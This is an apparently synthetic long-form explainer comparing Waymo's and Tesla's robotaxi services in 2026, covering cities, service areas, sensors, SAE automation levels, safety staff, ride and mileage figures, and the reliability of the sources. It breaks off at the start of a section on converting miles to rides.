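# Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxi services compared: cities, rides, safety staff, crash records and readiness for driverless operation

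## What are the two services, and what does "driverless" mean?

Waymo and Tesla both sell rides in robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers while software does the driving. A customer orders one through a phone app, as with Uber, and the car may arrive with nobody from the company inside. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began offering the public rides with no employee in the car in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Tesla, the electric car maker run by Elon Musk, started its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in every car. At the start of September 2026, Waymo had more than 4,000 cars running without safety drivers in 14 cities, and Tesla had a little over 200 in six, according to ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026).

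### Waymo

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. According to Waymo's timeline, the first goal was to drive ten uninterrupted 100-mile routes in a Toyota Prius, and the team did so within months. In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin in a small prototype named Firefly, which had a top speed of 25 mph. Waymo (2020) describes that trip as the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads.

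Ordinary customers could not order a driverless ride for another five years. In 2017 Waymo recruited "early riders" around Phoenix for trips in Chrysler Pacifica minivans. In the summer of 2019 it began carrying a few hundred of them without safety drivers, on condition that they kept quiet about it, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). Members of Waymo's public service still rode with an employee on board until October 8, 2020, when the company opened driverless rides to them. Before then, only 5 to 10 percent of its rides that year were driverless. Waymo planned to bring back some cars with employees on board later that year, partly to serve a larger area.

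Waymo grew faster in 2026. On September 1 it launched in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, bringing its total to 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). Two days later ABC News put the total at 14. Counts vary with how "city" and "service" are defined. Waymo also added a van, the Ojai, and opened it to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August, according to *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026).

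### Tesla

Tesla entered the taxi business as a maker of private cars. It sells a package called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while the owner watches the road and remains the driver.

Tesla's robotaxi service opened on June 22, 2025, with about ten Model Y SUVs in South Austin. Most of the invited riders were prominent online supporters of Tesla. Rides cost a flat $4.20, the cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight and less in bad weather, and a Tesla employee sat in the passenger seat on every ride, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. Tesla later moved the employees out of the cars, and by August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. In its second-quarter update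 to shareholders, Tesla (2026) reported that it had launched the service in three Florida cities in July and had started producing the Cybercab, a car built only as a robotaxi.

Dozens of Cybercabs went into service in Austin on September 3, 2026. The car has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's vice president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said anyone could ride, according to Slashdot's *Tesla Launches Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Robotaxi In Austin* (2026), which cited Business Insider. Passengers have little control over the driving. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*, they can start the trip, change the destination in the app, and touch "Pull Over" or "Support" on the screen.

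### How the cars see the road

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras pick out colors, signs and traffic lights. Radar bounces radio waves off objects to measure their distance and speed, and it works well in fog and darkness. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, by day or night. The sensors overlap by design, so that one may detect an object another misses. Waymo adopted this approach early, and its Firefly car already had all three sensors in 2015. Waymo's staff also prepare detailed maps of lanes, curbs, signals and similar features before a service opens. The car fixes its position by matching what it senses against the map, so the software can use more of its processing for whatever is moving or has changed. This approach requires extra hardware on each car and preparatory work in each city.

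Tesla's cars use only cameras, so the software has to infer distance from the images, much as a human driver does. A neural network drives the car. It is trained "end to end", meaning that video goes in and driving decisions come out, with few hand-written rules in between. Tesla trains the network on a large number of recordings from its customers' cars. Customers had driven 6 billion miles with FSD engaged by October 2025, according to the summary in Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Because ordinary Teslas have cameras too, Musk hopes eventually to turn hundreds of thousands of them into taxis with a software update. Cameras, like eyes, work badly in poor visibility. Federal regulators are investigating FSD's role in several crashes in fog, sun glare and similar conditions, one of which killed a pedestrian, ABC News reported. Those cars were privately owned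 and their drivers were supposed to be watching, so the crashes are more relevant to the sensors than to the taxi service.

### Level 2 and Level 4

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that companies, journalists and lawmakers draw on, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The levels depend mostly on who does the driving from moment to moment and who takes over when something goes wrong. Driving here includes watching for hazards and reacting to them, as well as steering and braking.

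At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, and a human driver does the rest, including watching the road and correcting the software's mistakes. SAE International expects mistakes because a Level 2 system cannot recognize or respond to everything it meets. FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system. Tesla tells shareholders in a footnote to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) that a driver must actively supervise it and that it "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

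At Level 4 the software does all of the driving and handles its own failures, so nobody inside needs to pay attention. If a computer module fails or the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, the car has to reach a safe stop by itself, for instance by switching on its hazard lights and parking on the shoulder. SAE International calls those conditions the operational design domain. They can include a mapped zone, a speed limit, certain weather or certain hours. Tesla's opening hours and bad-weather limits in 2025 were restrictions of this sort. Level 5 has no such restrictions, and neither company offers it. At Level 3 the human can look away but must take over when the car requests it.

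A system that does well at Level 2 may still be a long way from Level 4. Suppose, for illustration, that the software makes one serious mistake every 500 miles. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year will catch about two a month and may think highly of the product. Two hundred taxis that each cover 100 miles a day will make 40 such mistakes daily, with nobody at the wheel to catch them. The 6 billion customer miles likewise reflect the software and its drivers together. Tesla can use them to train the software and to measure how often drivers step in, but they don't include the crashes that alert drivers prevented.

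The level is a weak guide to quality. The manufacturer assigns it based on what it designed the system to do, and SAE International holds that no set of outside tests could conclusively establish it. A prototype designed for Level 4 is therefore still Level 4 while a test driver sits ready to take the wheel. The domain matters as much as the level, since airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the Level 4 definition for decades.

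### Driverless, or only apparently so

A robotaxi is *driverless* when it operates with no employee in the car. A *safety driver* is an employee at the wheel who can take over at any time, as on Waymo's public rides in Phoenix before October 2020. A *safety monitor* is an employee in another seat who can intervene, as on Tesla's first rides in Austin. Reporters use the words more loosely. ABC News calls Tesla's early staff safety drivers, and an S&P Global headline uses "driverless" for cars "with safety monitors", which are not driverless by these definitions.

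A monitor doesn't have to sit in the driver's seat to oversee the car. Passers-by in Austin saw an empty driver's seat, but the person beside it was there to watch the trip, and livestreams showed many monitors gripping a handle on the passenger side that may have held emergency controls (Engadget, *Tesla's first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas*, 2025). SAE International does not require a driver to sit in the driver's seat either. One of its examples of a "remote driver" is a person in the back who holds down a button while the car parks itself and lets go if a dog runs out.

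Staff can also supervise a taxi from outside it, and the taxi still counts as driverless in the sense used here. In January 2026, Tesla began running some Austin robotaxis with no employee inside, and a rider's video showed other cars following with staff aboard, according to The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors* (2026).

Staff in an office can also help, either by remote assistance or by remote driving. In *remote assistance*, the car stops or hesitates, a person looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a path, and the software continues to drive. SAE International's examples are suggesting a route around unexpected roadworks and identifying an object in the lane as an empty bag. In *remote driving*, the person steers, brakes or accelerates the car directly, which SAE International does not count as automation. The Cybercab has no steering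 wheel, so its passenger cannot be the driver, but a remote employee might still have to take over when the software fails. If the design relied on that, even occasionally, the car would be Level 3. According to the explainer *How is Tesla expected to remotely control its robotaxis*, Musk said at the Austin launch that people would monitor the fleet remotely, which could mean remote assistance, remote driving or neither.

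Tesla uses the term *unsupervised*, but its meaning has shifted. According to Webull's summary of the company's October 2025 earnings call, the Austin fleet had driven a quarter of a million "unsupervised" miles, at a time when monitors still rode in the cars. Tesla counted miles in the San Francisco Bay Area, where an employee sat at the wheel, as supervised. "Autonomous" and "self-driving" are also imprecise. SAE International advises against both terms, partly because people apply them to everything from driver assistance to cars with no human controls.

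### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders have four main kinds of source on what these cars do, and the best is data that companies must file with a regulator. The filings follow set definitions and come at regular intervals, in bad months as well as good ones. For example, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, as Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* from California Public Utilities Commission records. However, the companies do the counting themselves, and these data cover only California. Most Tesla robotaxis run in Texas and Florida, which restrict them less, so there is less of this evidence for Tesla's newer service. Official records are also limited to what they were set up to record. Texas's list counts registered cars, whether or not they are on the road. It had 1,107 Cybercabs in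 late November 2026, while riders had logged 518, according to Hale (2026) in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*.

Company statements are reliable on facts such as launch dates and prices, which any customer can check. They deserve more caution on performance, because the company chooses what to measure and when to report it. In October 2026 Musk declared victory over Waymo after Tesla's cars had covered more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) pointed out that Waymo was driving seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally. On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles without explaining whether the total included supervised trips or testing before the launch, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Waymo is also selective and does not disclose its exact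 fleet sizes, so Herger cites Bloomberg's estimates. Shareholder documents, such as the one in which Tesla described the limits of FSD, deserve more trust than social media posts, since a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors.

Crowd-sourced counts fill some of the gaps. Robotaxi Tracker, the best known, combines riders' sightings with public data. If riders record their sightings accurately, the count is a minimum, because it misses cars that nobody reports. It may also rise because more people have started reporting, even if the number of cars hasn't changed. The site's figure of just over 200 Teslas in early September covered only cars without safety drivers, whereas the 1,300 or more that Kothari took from it in December covered the whole fleet, including Cybercabs. Tesla's service certainly grew that autumn, but dividing one figure by the other would not measure that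 growth.

Journalists' test rides and passengers' videos are the weakest evidence for judging safety, but sometimes the best for disproving a claim. Serious crashes are rare enough that a poor system can get through hundreds of rides without one, and the people filming are not always neutral. Most of the first riders in Austin appeared to be Tesla fans, according to Engadget, though some still reported that several Waymos had driven past while they waited for a Tesla. But a single clip can settle a question of fact. A passenger's video revealed the chase cars behind Tesla's empty-looking taxis, which most headlines that week had left out.

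## Where can people ride, and what does "serving a city" mean?

By late October 2026, the public could ride with Waymo in 15 areas of the United States. By November 19, Tesla offered driverless rides in eight cities, all in Texas and Florida, and ran a ninth service in the San Francisco Bay Area with drivers at the wheel. Waymo also operated in the Bay Area and in all of Tesla's driverless cities except Fort Worth, though both companies had cars in neighboring Dallas. These totals are only a rough measure of reach because they leave out who may ride, how much of each city the cars cover and how long customers wait.

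### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo opens each city in stages, and San Diego went through all of them in less than a year. Waymo started driving there in late 2025, on the same day as in Las Vegas and Detroit, according to The Robot Report. At that stage it maps the streets and tests its routes with people at the wheel. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon run cars there with nobody at the wheel, at first only for its own employees. The first public riders, on September 1, came from a sign-up list with tens of thousands of names in each new city, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). Since October 14, anyone in San Diego has been able to download the app and order a car.

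Detroit has moved more slowly. Waymo began testing cars downtown without anyone at the wheel in early October 2026, as Kast and Grainer (2026) reported in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*. The public could not yet order rides in them.

The invitation stage can last for months and include many people. In Dallas, nearly 150,000 people from the sign-up list rode between February and August 4, when Waymo opened the service to everyone, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In Houston, more than 100,000 people from the list rode before the service opened to everyone on August 20.

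Waymo and reporters have both used "anyone" to describe services that were not yet open to everyone. In its July 2026 announcement, Waymo described a network of "over 10 cities" where anyone could download an app and order a car. Quartz (2026) listed 11 areas in service at the time, but people in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio still needed an invitation. Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* said anyone could now ride in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, when Waymo was still admitting people gradually.

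The table below shows Waymo's service as of late October. The areas are Bloomberg's figures from September 1, as Herger reproduced them, except the Las Vegas figure, which Waymo gave in October. None of these cars carries an employee, and Waymo advertises service 24 hours a day.

| Area | First public riders | Who may ride | Square miles | Airports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2020 (driverless) | Anyone | 350 | Phoenix Sky Harbor |
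| San Francisco Bay Area | By November 2024 | Anyone | Over 330 | San Francisco, San José |
| Los Angeles | By November 2024 | Anyone | Over 120 | |
| Austin | By November 2025 | Uber customers | 150 | |
| Atlanta | By November 2025 | Uber customers | Over 100 | |
| Miami | By February 2026 | Anyone since April 15, 2026 | 100 | |
| Dallas | February 2026 | Anyone since August 4 | 50 | Love Field in testing (August) |
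| Houston | February 2026 | Anyone since August 20 | 50 | |
| San Antonio | February 2026 | Anyone since October 14 | Over 60 | San Antonio |
| Orlando | February 2026 | Invited riders at opening | 60 | |
| Nashville | April 2026 | Invited riders, later anyone | 60 | |
| Denver | September 1, 2026 | Invited riders | 60 | |
| San Diego | September 1, 2026 | Anyone since October 14 | 50 | |
| Tampa | September 1, 2026 | Anyone since October 14 | 50 | |
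| Las Vegas | September 14, 2026 | Invited riders | 24 | Harry Reid |

Freeway access can make a service area much more useful, because crossing Los Angeles or Phoenix on ordinary streets may take much longer. Waymo introduced freeway rides in those two cities and the Bay Area in November 2025, initially for a select group of riders, according to ABC11's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix* (2025). The cars could travel up to the speed limit. A car that needed to pull over would aim to leave the freeway and find a safe spot on a nearby road, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Waymo later suspended freeway rides. In Dallas, it had not begun driverless freeway tests as of early August.

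Waymo often starts serving a city before its airport, because it also needs the airport's cooperation. In November 2025 Waymo had permission only to test at San Francisco International. By October 2026 it was carrying passengers there and at Phoenix Sky Harbor, according to McCarthy's *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport*. At the Las Vegas airport, the cars use dedicated zones at Terminals 1 and 3.

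Waymo has no public service abroad yet. In 2025 it planned to open in London in 2026, but in autumn 2026 it still described London as a planned deployment. It has put test vehicles on the road in Tokyo.

### How Tesla opens a city

Tesla opens its services more quickly than Waymo and with less information. It announced its Dallas and Houston services on April 18, 2026 with a one-line post on X, reproduced in Mahoning Matters' *Tesla Adds Two Unsupervised Robotaxi Cities as It Pushes Beyond EVs*. Tesla did not have a long invitation period like Waymo's. In Houston, anyone with Tesla's Robotaxi app could use the service inside the zone, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026).

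The list of cities below comes from Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (InsideEVs, November 19). Some opening dates come from Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Tracker* (2026), a vendor's page, so they deserve a little more caution than Waymo's own. Fort Worth and San Antonio probably joined after early September, when ABC News counted six Tesla cities, because the list has six driverless cities without those two.

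| City | Opened | Service area, as reported | Employee in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | June 22, 2025 | Whole metropolitan area since June 2026 | None by August 2026 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | By October 2025 | | Driver at the wheel |
| Dallas | April 18, 2026 | Small zone at launch | None (November) |
| Houston | April 18, 2026 | About 24 square miles of northwestern suburbs at launch | None (November) |
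| Miami | July 3, 2026 | Outlying neighborhoods (July) | None (November) |
| Tampa | Late July 2026 | Neighborhoods outside the center (July) | None (November) |
| Orlando | Late July 2026 | Neighborhoods outside the center (July) | None (November) |
| Fort Worth | Autumn 2026 | | None (November) |
| San Antonio | Autumn 2026 | | None (November) |

The last column simplifies a gradual change. Tesla's first Austin rides without monitors, on January 22, 2026, used only "a few" cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). When Tesla opened in Dallas and Houston three months later, part of its fleet still had employees in the driver's seat, Electrek (2026) reported. A city could therefore be "unsupervised" on Tesla's map while many of the company's cars were still supervised. The Bay Area cars have drivers because of California's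 rules, according to Kothari.

The Cybercab ran in Austin alone until Tesla began sending it to Dallas in November. Customers elsewhere get a Model Y.

### Thirteen, fourteen, fifteen or sixteen

Waymo reported a total of 14 cities on September 1, 2026. In one post that day, Herger, who blogs about self-driving cars, first gave 13 metropolitan areas, then included a table with 14 rows, and then said the true number was 15 if San José counted. His other post that day, *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver* (2026), listed 15 fleets. Two weeks later, he counted 16 in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (2026).

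The 13 looks like a slip, since his own table contradicts it. The counts of 14 and 15 differ because Waymo treats the whole Bay Area as one market, while Herger counts San José separately. San José has more residents than San Francisco and lies at the other end of the Bay. Waymo extended its Bay Area service there in November 2025, at first only to the city center, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

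Waymo has at least counted its cities consistently. It had 10 metropolitan areas in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). Nashville brought the total to 11, the three September 1 launches brought it to 14, and Las Vegas brought it to 15.

Tesla's total has the same problem, because Kothari lists Dallas and Fort Worth separately although they belong to one metropolitan area. Counting both San José and Fort Worth separately gives 16 places for Waymo and eight for Tesla. Merging each pair gives 15 and seven. Either way, Waymo serves about twice as many places without employees in the car, so the choice of method matters little as long as it is the same for both companies. Comparing Waymo's 15 with nine for Tesla would mix the two methods and include Tesla's Bay Area cars, which have drivers.

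A stricter test would count only places where anyone can ride. Waymo would then lose at least Denver and Las Vegas, where only invited riders could use the service as of its latest announcements. Tesla would keep all eight of its places, but that is little indication of how easy it is to get a Tesla ride.

### What a city count leaves out

Waymo doesn't cover the whole of its cities, let alone the suburbs around them, a common criticism that CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) noted. The shortfall varies a lot. In Denver, 60 square miles took in most of the city, from the University of Denver in the south to the U.S. 36 interchange on Interstate 25 in the north, according to The Colorado Sun. In Los Angeles, Waymo opened to everyone in November 2024 with nearly 80 square miles (Waymo, 2024), and even the roughly 120 it had by September 2026 left out most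 of the county.

Bloomberg's figures for the 14 areas add up to roughly 1,590 square miles. This is consistent with the total of more than 1,400 that Electrek reported in May, since the three cities that opened in September account for 160. Phoenix and the Bay Area make up more than 40 percent of the total. The figures are approximate. Bloomberg lists 60 square miles for Nashville, but Waymo gave 50 three weeks later when it opened the service there to teenagers.

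The number of cities is a poor measure of growth. On October 27, Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. This was more than it had gained by opening in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas combined, but it added no new cities.

A service area's location matters as much as its size. Waymo in Las Vegas and Tesla in Houston both started with about 24 square miles. Waymo's zone includes the Strip, the football stadium and, since October 21, the airport, so it covers many of the trips a visitor wants to make. Tesla's zone lay nearly 14 miles northwest of downtown Houston, around Jersey Village, Willowbrook and a 5.5-mile stretch of FM 1960. It may have suited residents shopping nearby, but they couldn't ride downtown.

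Tesla followed the same pattern in Florida. Its first zones in Miami, Tampa and Orlando were in less busy neighborhoods outside the city centers, according to a July 2026 Reuters story carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told analysts that the company wanted to use a small fleet to fix software and operating problems before adding many more cars. Starting small is a sensible way to test a taxi, but it means that a new city on Tesla's list added less service than the name suggested.

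### How long people wait

Reuters reporters tried Tesla's service in the weeks after the Dallas and Houston launches and found long waits and sometimes no available cars. In late July, when Tesla's vehicles were spread over several cities, a Wells Fargo analyst asked the company why they still numbered "in the dozens as opposed to hundreds". Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, replied that a few vehicles can still cover a lot of miles. That is true, but it does little to help a customer when every nearby car is busy.

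Both companies had more demand than cars. Waymo made people wait for an invitation, while Tesla let everyone into the app and made them wait for a car. Waymo therefore looks worse in a table of access rules and Tesla looks worse in a test ride, even if both have the same shortage of cars. Reuters' test is good evidence that Tesla had too few cars that spring, but it cannot show that a randomly chosen Dallas resident would have got a Waymo any sooner, because many people there were still on Waymo's waiting list.

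There don't seem to be comparable tests of Waymo's waiting times, or later ones of Tesla's after its fleet grew in the autumn.

### Austin, where both operate

Austin is the best place to compare the two services because Tesla has operated there longer than in any other city and Waymo has one of its larger fleets there.

| | Waymo in Austin | Tesla in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 150 square miles (September 2026) | Whole metropolitan area (since June 2026) |
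| Cars | Over 300 (September) | 13 to 20 without monitors (June), many more by November |
| Who can ride | Uber customers | Anyone with Tesla's Robotaxi app |
| Employee in the car | None | None by August |
| Waiting time | No comparable test | Long waits (June) |

Tesla had the larger service area by June, when CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026) reported the expansion. The article noted that Tesla's Austin service had very few cars and long waits, and that a larger area could make the waits worse. Miller's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Austin* (2026), published on an investment site, gives an estimate of 13 to 20 active cars. The source is weak, but the estimate is consistent with a total fleet "in the dozens" a month later.

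A larger service area can lengthen waits because the nearest free car tends to be farther away. If N free cars are scattered at random over A square miles, the average straight-line distance from a customer to the nearest one is about ½ × √(A/N) miles. This example assumes that one car in five is free and that both companies cover Waymo's 150 square miles, which is generous to Tesla. Waymo's 300 cars would leave 60 free, with the nearest about 0.8 miles away on average. Tesla's 20 cars would leave four free, with the nearest about 3 miles away. At 20 mph, the drive to the customer would take a little over two minutes for Waymo and about nine minutes for Tesla.

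Real cars gather where customers are, and roads are not straight, so these are not predictions. But the formula does show the trade-off, since covering four times the area with the same number of free cars doubles the typical distance. With only 20 cars, a busy evening can leave none free, as Reuters sometimes found in Dallas and Houston.

Tesla's fleet then grew quickly. Cybercabs joined in September, and for one week in October Tesla's cars covered more miles in Austin than Waymo's did. Most of the 518 Cybercabs riders had logged by late November were probably in Austin, since Tesla had only just sent the model to Dallas. That count may include cars that people saw once and weren't in regular service, so fewer were probably available on a given evening. Still, the long waits people reported in June are poor evidence of wait times in Austin in December.

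In Austin and Atlanta, people book Waymo's cars through Uber, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo officially launches self-driving robotaxis in San Antonio*. Uber also has human drivers, so a short wait in its app doesn't prove that a Waymo was nearby. Tesla's app offers only Tesla's cars, so when none is free the customer has to wait or go elsewhere. A fair test would time how long each company's own cars take to reach the same Austin addresses, at different hours over several weeks, and record failed requests.

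## How many rides, miles and cars does each service have?

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week with about 4,500 cars. Tesla publishes miles instead of rides. Judging by those miles, it probably gave between 30,000 and 60,000 driverless rides a week in September 2026. Tesla's fleet has grown quickly since, to 1,300 cars or more by early December on the broadest count.

### Waymo's rides

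In its February 2026 funding announcement, Waymo (2026) reported giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. It had given 15 million rides in 2025, over three times as many as in 2024, and more than 20 million in total. By late April it was giving more than 500,000 rides a week, double the number less than a year earlier, according to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in the *Q1 2026 earnings call*.

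The company then stopped updating the number. In July, Pichai (2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) mentioned Waymo's new van but gave no weekly figure, and Alphabet gave none in October. On November 17 a spokesperson still cited "over half a million trips each week", according to the forecasting site FutureSearch.

California's records supply some of the missing figures. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) publishes trip totals every quarter, and Hubbard converted them into weekly averages. The table shows these averages beside the company's national figures.

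| Period | Waymo's national figure, rides a week | California, rides a week (CPUC) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 250,000 | |
| Early February 2026 | Over 400,000 | |
| April 2026 | Over 500,000 | 330,400 |
| June 2026 | None given | About 315,000 |
| July and August 2026 | None given | About 288,000 |
| September 2026 | None given | About 357,000 |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" | Not yet published |

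Waymo went quiet about its ride numbers just as its California rides were falling. They fell by about 13 percent between April and the summer, which the company's announcements did not show. Hubbard thinks the drop may be explained by Waymo's decision to stop using freeways in the spring. It did not return to them until the end of July, more than two months later. Waymo may have had reasons other than the drop for saying less.

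Waymo's ridership in California recovered strongly in September to 1,528,823 rides, its busiest month there and 50 percent more than in September 2025. It completed 4.08 million rides in the third quarter, 3 percent fewer than in the second but 53 percent more than in the third quarter of 2025. Hubbard considers the year-on-year comparison for the quarter a little generous, because protests in Los Angeles had depressed ridership in the summer of 2025. September's weekly average was only about 8 percent higher than April's.

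The two columns also give a minimum for the national total. In April, Waymo gave over 500,000 rides a week, about 330,000 of them in California, so its other cities accounted for at least 170,000. If those cities gave at least as many rides in September, the national total was at least 527,000 a week. It was probably higher, since Waymo opened three more cities that month and was adding cars elsewhere. FutureSearch puts the current figure between 550,000 and 700,000. Waymo had been aiming for a million a week by the end of 2026.

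### The guess of four million trips a month

On the day of the September launches, Herger (2026) gave a much higher figure in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, a post also published in English. He estimated that Waymo's fleets together might provide about four million trips a month. That would be more than 930,000 a week, close to the company's target for the end of the year.

Herger started from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area. Bloomberg estimated that the Bay Area had more than 1,200 of at least 3,800 cars, a little under a third of the fleet, so he multiplied the Bay Area's rides by about three.

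The starting figure is probably wrong. Waymo's rides across California averaged 1.4 million a month in the second quarter, so Herger seems to have attributed the statewide total to the Bay Area alone. That total includes Los Angeles, where Bloomberg counted more than 900 cars. The CPUC's public files do not show how the rides divide between the two regions, because the trip counts for individual neighborhoods are redacted.

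The same method works if the rides and the cars cover the same territory. Including San Diego's few dozen cars, California had about 2,150 of the 3,800 cars, or 56 percent. Dividing September's 1.53 million rides by 0.56 gives about 2.7 million a month nationwide, or roughly 640,000 a week. This assumes that cars elsewhere are as busy as those in California. They may be less busy, because California had up to two-thirds of Waymo's rides in April. Using two-thirds gives 2.3 million a month.

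The 2,150 cars in California each gave about 24 rides a day in September. For the total that month to reach four million, the other 1,650 cars would have had to give about 50 a day each, although many of them were in cities that had opened that year, some only to invited riders. A total between 2.3 and 2.7 million is much more plausible.

### Waymo's miles, with and without passengers

Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said in late October that Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), a Chinese business news report. Waymo had counted over 270 million through the end of June.

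The October figure is almost certainly too low. Adding the 33.3 million miles Waymo drove in California between July and September would bring the total to 303 million by the end of September, without counting that quarter's miles in Phoenix, Atlanta or other cities. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, the total in late October would have been closer to 340 million. FutureSearch gives a similar rate for the second quarter, 3.9 million miles a week, and 6 million a week by November 24.

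Miles have grown faster than rides because, as the California data show, Waymo's cars are driving a larger share of their miles empty. In the third quarter, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles there had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Like human taxi and Uber drivers, the cars have to drive some empty miles to collect customers, recharge and move toward areas of expected demand. As the service matured, the share of miles with passengers aboard rose from 45 percent to a peak of about 58 percent, but in the latest quarter it lost about half of that gain.

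The CPUC's figures for Waymo are consistent with each other, which is a reason to trust them. Waymo's 4.08 million rides averaged 4.25 miles each, or 17.3 million miles in total. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles and had a rider aboard for 52.1 percent of them, which is also 17.3 million miles.

The same calculation for the second quarter gives about 16.6 million miles with riders and 11.6 million without. Miles without riders rose to about 16 million in the third quarter.

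| California, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | About 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| All miles | About 28.2 million | 33.3 million |
| Miles with a rider aboard | About 16.6 million | About 17.3 million |
| Empty miles | About 11.6 million | About 16 million |
| Average trip | 3.93 miles | 4.25 miles |

About 85 percent of the extra miles were empty. Most of the growth came from cars with no ride assigned, whose miles rose by half in one quarter. Waymo's cars drove 0.92 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, up from 0.70 in the spring.

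Hubbard suggests several explanations, which could all be partly right. Waymo kept adding cars through a slow July and August, so it may have had more cars than customers. In mid-August the CPUC approved a much larger service area that included Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo was preparing new territory, and its cars may have been driving there before they took passengers. Cars may also have been badly distributed while freeway access was returning.

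Fourth-quarter data should help to separate these explanations. If Waymo had too many cars for its riders, the empty share of miles should have fallen in September, when rides jumped by 24 percent, but the CPUC's quarterly mileage total would not show that. A fall in the fourth quarter would fit either the slow summer or the freeway problem, while a continued rise would point to expansion. Waymo complicated this test in November by again suspending driverless freeway rides, after an order from California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

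A service that includes empty miles in its total will look larger than one that reports only miles with passengers, even if both carry the same number of people. In the California figures, total miles are almost twice the miles with passengers.

### Tesla's miles

Tesla's figures have changed in wording as well as size:

| Date (2026) | Tesla's figure |
|---|---|
| July | About 2.5 million paid miles, over 380,000 of them unsupervised |
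| September 3 | Over 1 million unsupervised miles |
| End of September | Nearly 2 million unsupervised miles |
| December 2 | 10 million "autonomous" miles |

These figures are all running totals. In July, about 85 percent of the paid miles still came from trips with a Tesla employee in the car. Elluswamy gave the unsupervised figure on Tesla's second-quarter earnings call, according to Compton (2026), *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. By the end of September, the unsupervised total was nearly 3.2 million kilometers (2 million miles), eight times what it had been a quarter earlier, according to 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, on the Chinese site Tencent News. Tesla said the total was growing by a double-digit percentage every week.

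The dates support that claim. Going from 380,000 to a million in six weeks requires growth of about 17 percent a week, and doubling again by the end of September requires about 20 percent a week. That is fast, though such growth is easier from a small base. Waymo's weekly miles took about half a year to rise by 50 percent.

It is unclear whether Tesla's totals include miles driven without a passenger. "Paid" suggests that a customer was aboard, which would exclude the drive to the pickup. The 380,000 unsupervised miles would exclude it too if they were a subset of the paid miles. But Tesla's later figures dropped the word "paid", and the company does not appear to have defined "paid" or "unsupervised". An empty car driving to a pickup is unsupervised in the ordinary sense, so the total could include those miles. Tesla could also have counted test driving, since it runs cars without passengers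 before a service opens.

The December total of 10 million miles may also include supervised trips. If all of those miles were unsupervised, the total grew fivefold in nine weeks, or about 20 percent a week. If they included the 2.1 million supervised paid miles driven by July, unsupervised miles grew about 16 percent a week. An analyst on Tesla's October earnings call put the rate at about 15 percent, according to 苏. That is weak evidence that the total includes supervised miles, because Tesla was adding Cybercabs quickly and growth could have sped up after the call.

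### From miles to rides

Tesla's miles can be turned into a rough number of rides with a simple formula:

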